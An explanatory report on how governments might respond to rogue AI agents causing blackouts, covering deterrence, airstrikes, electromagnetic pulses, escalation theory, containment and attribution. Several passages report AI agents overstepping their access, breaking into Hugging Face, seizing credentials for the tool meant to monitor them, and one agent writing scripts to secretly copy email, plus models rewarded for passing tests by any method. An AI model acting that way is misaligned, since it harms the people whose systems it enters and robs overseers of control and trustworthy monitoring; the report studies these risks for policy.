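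The threat of delay may not deter a government that expects to gain enormously from success. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would gain 100 from a successful project and lose 5 from a failed one. If *q* is the probability that sabotage makes the project fail, going ahead benefits the state on average as long as 100(1 − *q*) is greater than 5*q*. This holds for any *q* below about 95 per cent, so sabotage would have to be almost certain to work before it deterred the state. If rivals also threatened enough punishment to raise the loss from failure to 100, a *q* of just over 50 per cent would be enough to deter it. MIRI expects MAIM to drift towards this kind of punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and considers such threats much more likely to escalate. It accepts that cautious leaders might give up at a lower *q* than such calculations suggest.

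Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make a similar objection. A government loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to complete it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it also refused to negotiate, they argue, other governments would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justifiably consider stronger action.

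But fortified computers are poor evidence of aggression, because a developer may be protecting its models from criminals, as other countries should want it to do. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. MAIM relies on foreign intelligence services being able to get into these computers, and it is difficult to let them in while keeping criminals out.

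The arrangement may also become more dangerous as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would be left with only the threat of missiles. A worried government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, but argues that governments could deliberately increase both.

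MAIM also assumes that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade or coerce a nuclear power whose forces were properly arranged, because that power's leaders could still threaten to use their nuclear weapons. If he is right, governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. His argument does not cover a loss of control over AI, which would still give them a reason to intervene.

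Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about the technology than on what it can do. A government might attack out of fear of a capability that its rival will never have. Even a small chance of success could tempt it, because some ways of attacking an AI project cost very little, whereas invading a country is expensive even when it succeeds. But Mueller thinks China's leaders may have no interest in sabotaging American projects, because they could let American companies do the expensive work, copy the results and try to make better use of them.

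More recent proposals rely less on mutual vulnerability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and assurance, and with greater resilience. These measures might prevent a war over AI, but they would not stop a dangerous project in a country that refused to show restraint.

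### Enforcing a treaty by airstrike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a different argument for military force in *TIME* magazine in 2023. He called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the halt. The airstrikes, which attracted most of the attention, were a means of enforcing the agreement. MIRI recounts the proposal in its critique of MAIM.

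Unlike a unilateral attacker, the treaty's members would announce the rule in advance and accept the same halt themselves, so a strike would not protect their own lead. A government could avoid a strike by staying below the limit. Under MAIM, by contrast, each state judges for itself whether a rival's project is too dangerous, and may be running a similar project of its own. A treaty could also use a trigger that is easier to observe, such as a breach of the limits on chips and computation that Scher and colleagues propose. An unregistered cluster of chips is difficult to find, but easier to find than an improvement in an algorithm.

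The proposal can work only if there is some level of AI development that governments can detect and interrupt, and if interrupting it would prevent anyone from building AI that is smarter than people. Once a few ordinary computers were enough to train a dangerous model, there would be no suitable target for a strike. MIRI therefore wants the red lines drawn early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

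A country that has not joined the treaty may reject both its rules and the members' right to enforce them, and whether such a strike would be legal is a separate problem. A treaty also does little to reduce the danger of bombing a nuclear power. Its main practical advantage is that it would have given the target a clear warning and a way to comply. The strike is meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built, so it would be of limited use on the first evening of the scenario, when the agents are already running in many countries.

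### AI tools that hunt the rogue system

If the agents had spread too widely for strikes, governments might send other software after them. Vermeer discusses two speculative kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across networks and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. The hunter would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to adapt to a capable opponent, yet stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that adaptability and control may conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than his other two options, an internet shutdown and a nuclear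 pulse. But nobody has shown that either tool would work, and a failed hunter could become a second rogue AI.

### A nuclear pulse as a last resort

The most extreme proposal is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) attack, which would use nuclear explosions in space to damage the hardware a rogue AI depends on. Vermeer finds that it would be viable only if four assumptions held.

The first is that the pulse would damage that hardware enough. Vermeer thinks nobody could know this without setting one off. Ordinary buildings weaken a pulse, and a building with metal siding and no windows reduces its strength about tenfold. Large computing facilities may be well shielded in this way. Power lines are more exposed, so an attack could black out a region and leave many of the computers in it undamaged. The AI would then lose those computers only while they had no other source of electricity.

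The second assumption is that there would be enough suitable weapons and delivery vehicles. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. For a global attack, he gives a deliberately extreme example in which the pulses must cover a tenth of the Earth's land. That is about 15 million square kilometres, which would take about 150 detonations. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough or if the attacker had a short list of targets, such as the data centres of one country.

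Third, the attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed the people fighting it. They would lose electricity, communications and computers, which they might need to find the remaining copies. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before they did. Vermeer concludes that an attack could make sense only against a threat to the survival of humanity or of the US government, and only if the attack would do no more harm than the threat itself.

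The fourth assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Vermeer writes that without communication between governments and some credible signal of intent, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Another government would detect American missiles and nuclear explosions, and then its power grid and communications would fail. An enemy planning to destroy its nuclear forces might well disable those systems first. The government would have to decide whether to launch its own weapons while it still could, and Vermeer warns that even US partners might respond in kind.

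An American president could explain that the target was an AI, but a president planning a real first strike would have reason to say the same. The message might also fail to arrive, or arrive over networks that the agents had already entered, so the recipients could not be sure who had sent it. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on how to verify the emergency and who would carry out the attack, but that would require much of the cooperation that the attack was supposed to make unnecessary. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a global attack.

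## The case for treating the incident as an attack by a state

Supporters of retaliation argue that an enemy may already have started a war. In the scenario, much of the computing power behind the blackouts comes from data centres in a rival state, and supporters would hold that state's government responsible unless it could show that it was not. This is their response to the objection that a strike on the agents' hardware could start a war that nobody intended.

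The main argument for treating the incident as an attack by a state is that doing so would help deter future attacks. If a government can escape punishment by saying its AI agents acted alone, every government with capable agents can use the same excuse. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would cost it 40. The threat of retaliation then deters the attack as long as the probability of retaliation is above 25 per cent. If investigators can trace 60 per cent of such attacks and the victim always retaliates when they do, the threat deters the attack. But if the victim accepts the excuse in two out of three traced cases, the probability falls to 20 per cent and the attack becomes worthwhile. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that attackers who stay hidden weaken deterrence by punishment. The excuse that agents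 had escaped would weaken it further, because a government could use that excuse to avoid punishment even after investigators had traced the attack.

Holding governments responsible for any agents running on their territory would also give them good reason to supervise their AI companies. But it would let a criminal group or a third state provoke a war between two countries by planting agents in one of them.

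Supporters also worry that if the victims wait, the attacker could prepare its next move while they are still trying to restore their electricity. Other rivals might exploit the confusion, perhaps by seizing disputed territory while the victims' armies are delivering water at home. The urgency depends on whether a victim could still retaliate later. If Fearon is right that a nuclear power with properly arranged forces keeps its deterrent even against far better AI, such a country can safely wait a week. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a strong ally has less time, especially if the agents are getting into its military communications. But Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

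### What governments have said they would do

NATO has declared that a cyberattack on one member can trigger Article 5, its commitment to collective defence, so the response could in principle involve conventional or nuclear force. The European Leadership Network, a security policy institute, observed that the allies seemed never to have seriously discussed how severe an attack would have to be to trigger Article 5.

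American statements have also left the threshold vague. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for the political science website Good Authority, explain that the Defense Department's 2015 cyber strategy kept every option open without explicitly threatening nuclear retaliation. The Obama administration promised "proportional responses", and the United States answered cyberattacks mostly with diplomatic, legal or economic measures. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. It did not say whether a cyberattack could qualify. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but that pledge does not rule out a conventional response.

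A government cannot learn from any of these statements what to expect if it loses control of its own agents. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends balancing ambiguity with credible signals about red lines. Ambiguity can deter an attacker, but in the scenario it would also leave an innocent rival unsure whether the victims were about to attack it.

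### Why governments fight wars they would rather avoid

War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or go to war. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon argues that rational leaders might still fail to agree on such a split for two main reasons.

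One explanation for war is that leaders have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If both players were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they knew, but each would also want a better deal and might bluff to get it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" whether or not Russia meant to fight. Leaders may also keep true information secret to protect a military advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew that its army was stronger than Russia believed, but explaining how it planned to win might have made victory less likely.

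If the rival state in the scenario denied releasing the agents, the victims would learn nothing, because a guilty government would deny it too. It could open its data centres and intelligence records to foreign investigators, but they might discover military secrets. Shutting down the data centres that run the agents would be more convincing, since a guilty government would lose its weapon as well as the data centres' business. A shutdown still would not prove innocence, because an attacker might also shut them down once the attack had served its purpose.

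Fearon's other reason is that governments may be unable to trust each other's promises, even when they agree on the facts. He compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot.

Peace is harder to keep the more a country gains by attacking first. Let *p<sub>f</sub>* be the country's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p<sub>s</sub>* its chance if it strikes second, and *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* the two sides' costs of war as shares of what is at stake. A settlement can hold without outside enforcement only if *p<sub>f</sub>* − *p<sub>s</sub>* is less than *c<sub>A</sub>* + *c<sub>B</sub>*. In the $100 example, the combined costs are 0.4. If the country wins 60 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 40 per cent when it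 strikes second, the difference is 0.2 and some settlements would hold. At 75 and 25 per cent, the difference is 0.5 and none would. An AI emergency could increase the difference if each government thought the agents were about to disable its forces.

Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself, since European leaders had lived in peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer settlements would hold.

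A shift in power can also make promises worthless. A government that expects to become weaker may choose to fight now, since its rival cannot make a binding promise not to demand more later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. In the scenario, the shift might take only days. If the agents were disabling one country's electricity and communications while its rival's still worked, the victim would grow weaker every day, and nobody could enforce a promise by the rival not to take advantage.

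### The fear of a surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how fear itself might lead to war. He imagined going downstairs with a gun at night and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

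Schelling found that these fears do not build on each other if both sides are rational and know the same facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that probability is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both sides choose peace. If it is above 50 per cent for either side, both attack. Worrying about the other side's worries makes no difference in either case.

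Fear of an attack can make governments more likely to attack by mistake. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a warning system that might mistake a seagull for an attacking plane. Officials who fear an attack will demand less evidence before they respond, so a false alarm is more likely to provoke them. The other side then has more to fear and demands less evidence too. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the process may settle down or end in war.

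AI agents could make false alarms more likely. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear power might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage, or malware could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones. Agents that copy themselves might spread the same way without anyone ordering it.

### From precaution to the edge of war

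Suppose that one of the countries without power and the rival that hosts the data centres both have nuclear weapons, and that neither released the agents. They could still come close to war in six steps.

1. The victim disconnects its government and military networks to keep the agents out. It also disperses its aircraft and raises military readiness, because it might be unable to do so later.
2. The rival sees the aircraft move and loses the intelligence it had been collecting from those networks. A country preparing to attack would do the same things.
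3. The rival puts its own forces on alert and closes its networks to foreigners, including the investigators who were tracing the agents.
4. The victim suspects that the rival is destroying evidence. It breaks into the rival's military command systems to find out whether an attack is coming.
5. The rival discovers the intrusion but cannot tell whether it is spying or sabotage. Afraid of losing contact with its missiles, it authorises local commanders to fire them if headquarters falls silent.
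6. The agents reach a military communications network, and one of those commanders loses contact with headquarters.

The governments could interrupt this sequence at several points. The victim could explain its precautions before taking them, although the rival might not believe it. The rival could keep the investigators' connection open or refuse to give local commanders the authority to fire.

### How people respond to cyberattacks

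*Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that decades of research have found neither the death and destruction that early forecasters predicted nor a general tendency for digital conflict to escalate. But this may be partly because attackers have avoided the kind of damage that would provoke a military response. Healey and Jervis (2020) think that optimists and pessimists about escalation are each partly right. They describe four mechanisms, including "Pressure Release" and "Spark", and examine them in settings from relative peace to impending war. A calm response in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how states would respond if their armies were already on alert.

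Kreps and Schneider tested whether people react differently to cyberattacks that do the same harm as other attacks. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and asked each to read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the damage varied. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, the proportion willing to retaliate with airstrikes was:

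| Means of attack | Support for airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 42% |
| Conventional attack | 55% |
| Nuclear attack | 62% |

Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have found it hard to imagine a cyberattack that killed thousands. People may also find cyberattacks less frightening than bombs, or recognise that the culprit is harder to identify. *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that the reason for the difference remains unclear. If respondents failed to imagine such an attack, the difference could disappear after a real one. Although respondents were more restrained after a cyberattack, 42 per cent is still considerable support for bombing another country.

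Other experiments suggest that deaths weaken restraint. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues) found that lethal cyberattacks increase public demand for military retaliation. Its main experiment had 1,848 respondents in the United States, Britain and Israel. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans generally support answering a cyberattack in kind, but become willing to go further as casualties and economic damage grow. They also want harsher retaliation when the attacker is a terrorist group or a state agency.

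Leaders might be more cautious than the public. Kreps and Schneider cite evidence from crisis games that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

### A war game with nuclear weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on the later steps of the path. It reports on a war game run over several years with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally powerful neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

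The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that would probably cut the neighbour off from its nuclear forces. A second learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon to use against them. A third was in both positions, and a fourth was in neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9 per cent did so in the second, and all of them had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own, and 11 per cent among teams that had both the weapon and the weakness. Teams that had only the weakness often became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of one. This is evidence against the idea that a frightened government would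 rush to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

The game gives more support to the fourth and fifth steps of the path. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Many players thought it less provocative than other military action. Over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or turned to automatic launch systems. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even without a nuclear attack. AI agents that entered that network by accident could trigger the same order.

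Schneider and colleagues could not test the whole path, because no opponent responded to the teams' decisions. If a team raised its alert level, for example, its neighbour did not raise its own in response. The players also knew who had attacked them, unlike those in Smith and colleagues' exercise on AI agents.

Past crises provide little evidence to fill these gaps. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, noted that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability Networked Instability* argues that far too much of the literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyberattacks can do and how leaders would respond. A researcher interviewed in the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and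 Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends starting from the better evidence on cyber operations in conventional settings. She considers comparisons with Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 irresponsible because they focus attention on worst cases or events that may never happen.

The scenario is a worst case, and it differs from most of the evidence because it combines many deaths with no known culprit. The deaths would probably increase support for force. Doubt about the culprit might reduce it, but only until a leader named one. Fearon notes that leaders can make a threat more credible by making it politically damaging at home for them to back down. An accusation on the first evening could make backing down damaging before investigators had any good evidence, and the leader would find it hard to withdraw the accusation if it proved wrong.

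## The case for limited containment and investigation first

If the evidence changes, a government can reconnect a few hundred isolated machines much more easily than it can undo bombing a data centre or publicly accusing a rival. A government that began with limited containment on the first evening could still order a wider shutdown on the second, when investigators might know how the agents were spreading.

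The case for starting with limited containment and investigation is that most alarms will turn out to be less serious than they look, while drastic measures are certain to do harm. Defenders may also need some of the AI systems that a shutdown would turn off.

### What limited containment includes

Gruetzemacher lists closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems and defensive AI among his mildest measures against an adversary. In the scenario, engineers would disconnect the machines on which they had found the agents, copy the machines' logs before anyone wiped them, and cancel any stolen passwords. Operators would disconnect the controls of power stations and water pumps from outside networks, even where they had found no infection, and run the equipment by hand if they could. Circuit breakers could stop a runaway interaction between harmless agents. Most of these steps make sense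 whoever released the agents.

The two countries hosting the data centres would receive a list of machines to isolate instead of a demand to close whole buildings. A rival could agree to this without giving up much. If it refused even that, the other governments would learn more about its intentions than if it refused to shut down its computing industry.

But the agents in the scenario have already spread to several countries, so the list would be long, and parts of it would be out of date before anyone acted on it.

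### Why most alarms would be false

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day, which would come to about 4,100 a year. If one of these were the start of a real emergency, and officials were certain to recognise it but mistook 1 per cent of the others for emergencies, they would raise about 41 false alarms a year and one true one. Any given alarm would then have about a 2 per cent chance of being real. A government that shut down its networks at every alarm would do so about once every nine days.

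This argument is strongest for alarms that rest on a few strange log entries. It is weaker on the first evening of the scenario, when the power has already failed in two countries. By then the leaders know the incident is serious, but they don't know whether the agents will do something much worse.

Investigation can also make an alarming incident look more ordinary. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, argued that the OpenAI agents' behaviour did not prove AI was out of control. ANI's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails* quotes her view that people had set the wrong boundaries and rewarded the models for passing a test by any method that worked. Agents that misbehave for these reasons can still do great damage, but they may be easier to stop than agents that are trying to survive.

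### The AI that defenders need

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself before OpenAI contacted it. The intrusion lasted about four days, and the agents spent two of them on reconnaissance. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reported that an AI system that sorts security alerts helped spot the agents. The company then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days.

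Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

If a government had shut down those computers, Hugging Face would have lost its fastest way to investigate the attack. Closing the commercial services that had blocked its requests would not have affected this part of the work. The case therefore gives governments a good reason to exempt defenders' own computers from a shutdown, but not to leave all AI running.

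### Normal technology and the Rideout strategy

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is one of the fullest arguments against drastic AI policies. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, so the figure reflected only the astronomers' uncertainty, which further measurements resolved.

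The comparison supports investigating first, but the astronomers had seven years and the asteroid could not evade observation. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to discover bad behaviour early, because a system must perform minor tasks reliably before anyone trusts it with important ones. That would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke into its internal systems without ever being given access.

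*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors, lists three features that can make a government measure extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A shutdown on the first evening would follow real harm, but it would burden millions of bystanders and probably rely on emergency powers. It would therefore need strong evidence under this standard, though it would not be ruled out.

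Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own weaknesses, all of which would be useful whether or not AI proves to be a normal technology. They also favour releasing models openly, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because adoption is slow, but accept that slow adoption does not delay attackers. Their timeline is therefore no reason to expect an emergency to develop slowly.

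The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes even the prediction that adoption will be slow. It also rejects the claim that people could manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. If the critics are right, waiting is more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, but their main concern is war. Under their Rideout strategy, the United States would try to keep as many long-term options open as possible and to avoid strategic disaster, whatever the course of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). It would not try to win the race to the technology or slow it down. They propose this for the years before an emergency. A leader who applied the same reasoning on the first evening of an emergency would probably prefer isolation to a missile strike,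 because isolation leaves more choices for the next day.

Resilience may also give a country an economic advantage. Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that in a world where AI accidents are normal, even a modest lead in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know their country can get through it.

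### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the remedy

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet, the Associated Press reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). President Trump rejected the call for two reasons.

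Trump doubted both the danger of AI and the proposed remedy, a slowdown. He dismissed the warnings as a hoax and said in a phone call broadcast at a conference, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A person could believe all of Amodei's warning and still fear that a slowdown would give China the lead.

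Other Republicans relied more on the second kind of doubt. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed some safety measures but opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. In a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that they should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

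Evidence about the agents can remove doubt about the danger. Logs that showed them searching for the passwords to a power grid might persuade a leader who had thought the warnings were a hoax. But a leader who expected China to keep its data centres running during an American shutdown would still need evidence that China was shutting down too.

Trump's statements concerned the pace of development, so they are weak evidence of how he would respond to an emergency. He also acknowledged that some regulation is needed, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). His administration had already restricted access to Fable 5 in June, and in September he boasted that it had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A president who refuses to slow AI research might still order a sudden shutdown, especially of one company's models.

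### What a day of waiting is worth

Two leaders who agree about the danger and the remedy can still disagree about when to act. In an invented example, an immediate shutdown is certain to work but does 10 units of harm. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and the threat has a 2 per cent chance of being real. Never acting would do 20 units of harm on average, so an immediate shutdown is better than ignoring the threat.

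The leaders could also wait a day, after which investigators would know the truth. If the threat is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, there is a probability *q* that nobody can contain it any longer. Otherwise a shutdown still works and still costs 10. The average cost of waiting is therefore

0.02 × (1,000*q* + 10(1 − *q*)),

which simplifies to 0.2 + 19.8*q*. Waiting is better than an immediate shutdown only while *q* is below about 0.495.

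A leader who puts *q* at 0.1 expects a loss of about 2.2 from waiting, and waits. One who puts it at 0.8 expects a loss of about 16, and orders the shutdown. Each may think the other reckless or hysterical, although they disagree only about how quickly the agents could get beyond reach. If the probability of the threat were 10 per cent instead of 2, waiting would be better only while *q* was below about 0.09.

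Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations. They argue that nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model to derive the probabilities from, so the estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to let the calculation decide the matter, but a leader who refuses to estimate *q* still has to choose between waiting and acting. The example also shows that investigators should first try to find out how fast the agents are spreading. They may be able to measure this by counting infected machines every few hours, long before they know who released the agents or why.

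The example favors waiting because it assumes that one day is enough to learn the truth. If the chance of learning it within a day is only one in five, and leaders who are still unsure will order the shutdown anyway, waiting is better only while *q* is below about 0.1.

### When the evidence comes too late

The main objection to waiting is that action is easiest early on, when the evidence may be least clear. When only one data centre is infected, a government can isolate it easily but may have no proof that anything is wrong.

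OpenAI's experience suggests that the uncertainty can last much longer than a day. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* reports that before the July break-in, agents in a training run gained internet access within two weeks and administrator privileges within six. OpenAI noticed them only when they crashed a server. It needed about two months, and Hugging Face's public disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. In a later incident, agents obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. Even though containment worked, Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

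Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities, and that people cannot contain a problem they cannot detect. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could develop faster than people can make decisions. If he is right, *q* could be close to 1 before a cabinet meets.

The best reply is that limited containment can lower *q* during the investigation. If *q* is 0.6 in the invented example, the loss from waiting is about 12, and an immediate shutdown is better. But suppose that isolating the known machines adds a loss of 1 and halves *q* to 0.3. Containing the agents and investigating for a day then leads to a total loss of about 7, which is less than the loss from a shutdown.

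This reply depends on the isolation slowing the agents. It might not if they had hidden copies or moved elsewhere in response to the first disconnections. Investigators could check by continuing to count infected machines. If the number kept rising, the government would have good reason to order a wider shutdown without waiting to learn the agents' purpose.

Governments would do better to agree before an emergency on what would trigger a wider shutdown and on a deadline for the investigation. They could then prepare the shutdown while investigators worked. Without a deadline, governments could easily treat an inconclusive report on the first day as a reason to wait for another report.

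## How attribution changes the response

Engineers can isolate an infected machine without knowing who released the agents, but most of the larger decisions depend on attribution. In the scenario, some of the agents run in a rival state's data centres, and the victims have to choose between hiding their plans from that state, in case it is the attacker, and sending it their evidence, in case it is the partner they need most.

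### Three kinds of attribution

Technical attribution means identifying which system did the damage and who was operating it. Legal attribution means determining whose act it was under the law, for example whether a state must answer for what a company did. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame somebody in public.

The three can differ. A government may know which foreign agency broke into its networks and keep quiet, because an accusation would reveal how it found out. It may also name a culprit before its engineers have finished investigating. But when human spies break into a network, all three usually lead to the spies, their agency and the state that runs it.

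With AI agents, these answers can involve several countries. In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian firm rents an agent from an American developer. The agent runs in an Irish data centre and shuts down a hospital in Kenya.

Kenyan investigators would first trace the traffic to Ireland. They would then need the data centre's customer records and the developer's logs, which are subject to different countries' laws. If the agent had been using a stolen account, the customer records would name the account's owner, who would be another victim. If the model's weights were public, the developer might have no logs.

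Even a developer with complete records may not know why its agent acted as it did. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, the Hindustan Times reported. The agent never ran them. OpenAI wasn't sure why the agent wrote them, but suspected the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

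The legal question is hard because perhaps no one intended what happened. The Brazilian firm wanted its invoices processed, the developer wanted to sell a useful product, and the data centre's owner knew nothing about either. A court could still find that one of them had been careless. International law has separate tests for when a company's conduct counts as a state's.

Politically, the Kenyan government could blame Brazil, the United States, Ireland or nobody. "An American AI attacked our hospital" would be accurate in a sense, but many people would hear it as an accusation against Washington. A government might also find it hard to tell bereaved families that nobody meant any harm, especially if one of the possible culprits was already an enemy.

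### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise provides some evidence that advisers' recommendations depend on whom they blame. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared.

RAND invited government players from the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce. Seven of the 50 players were current or former senior officials, and ten were current or former government staff. Eleven of these 17 people took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts. Each of the other runs had between one and three officials.

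In the first turn, the players did not know who had carried out the cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They considered several possible culprits, and their preferred response to each required something different from China.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
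| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks | Essential partner |

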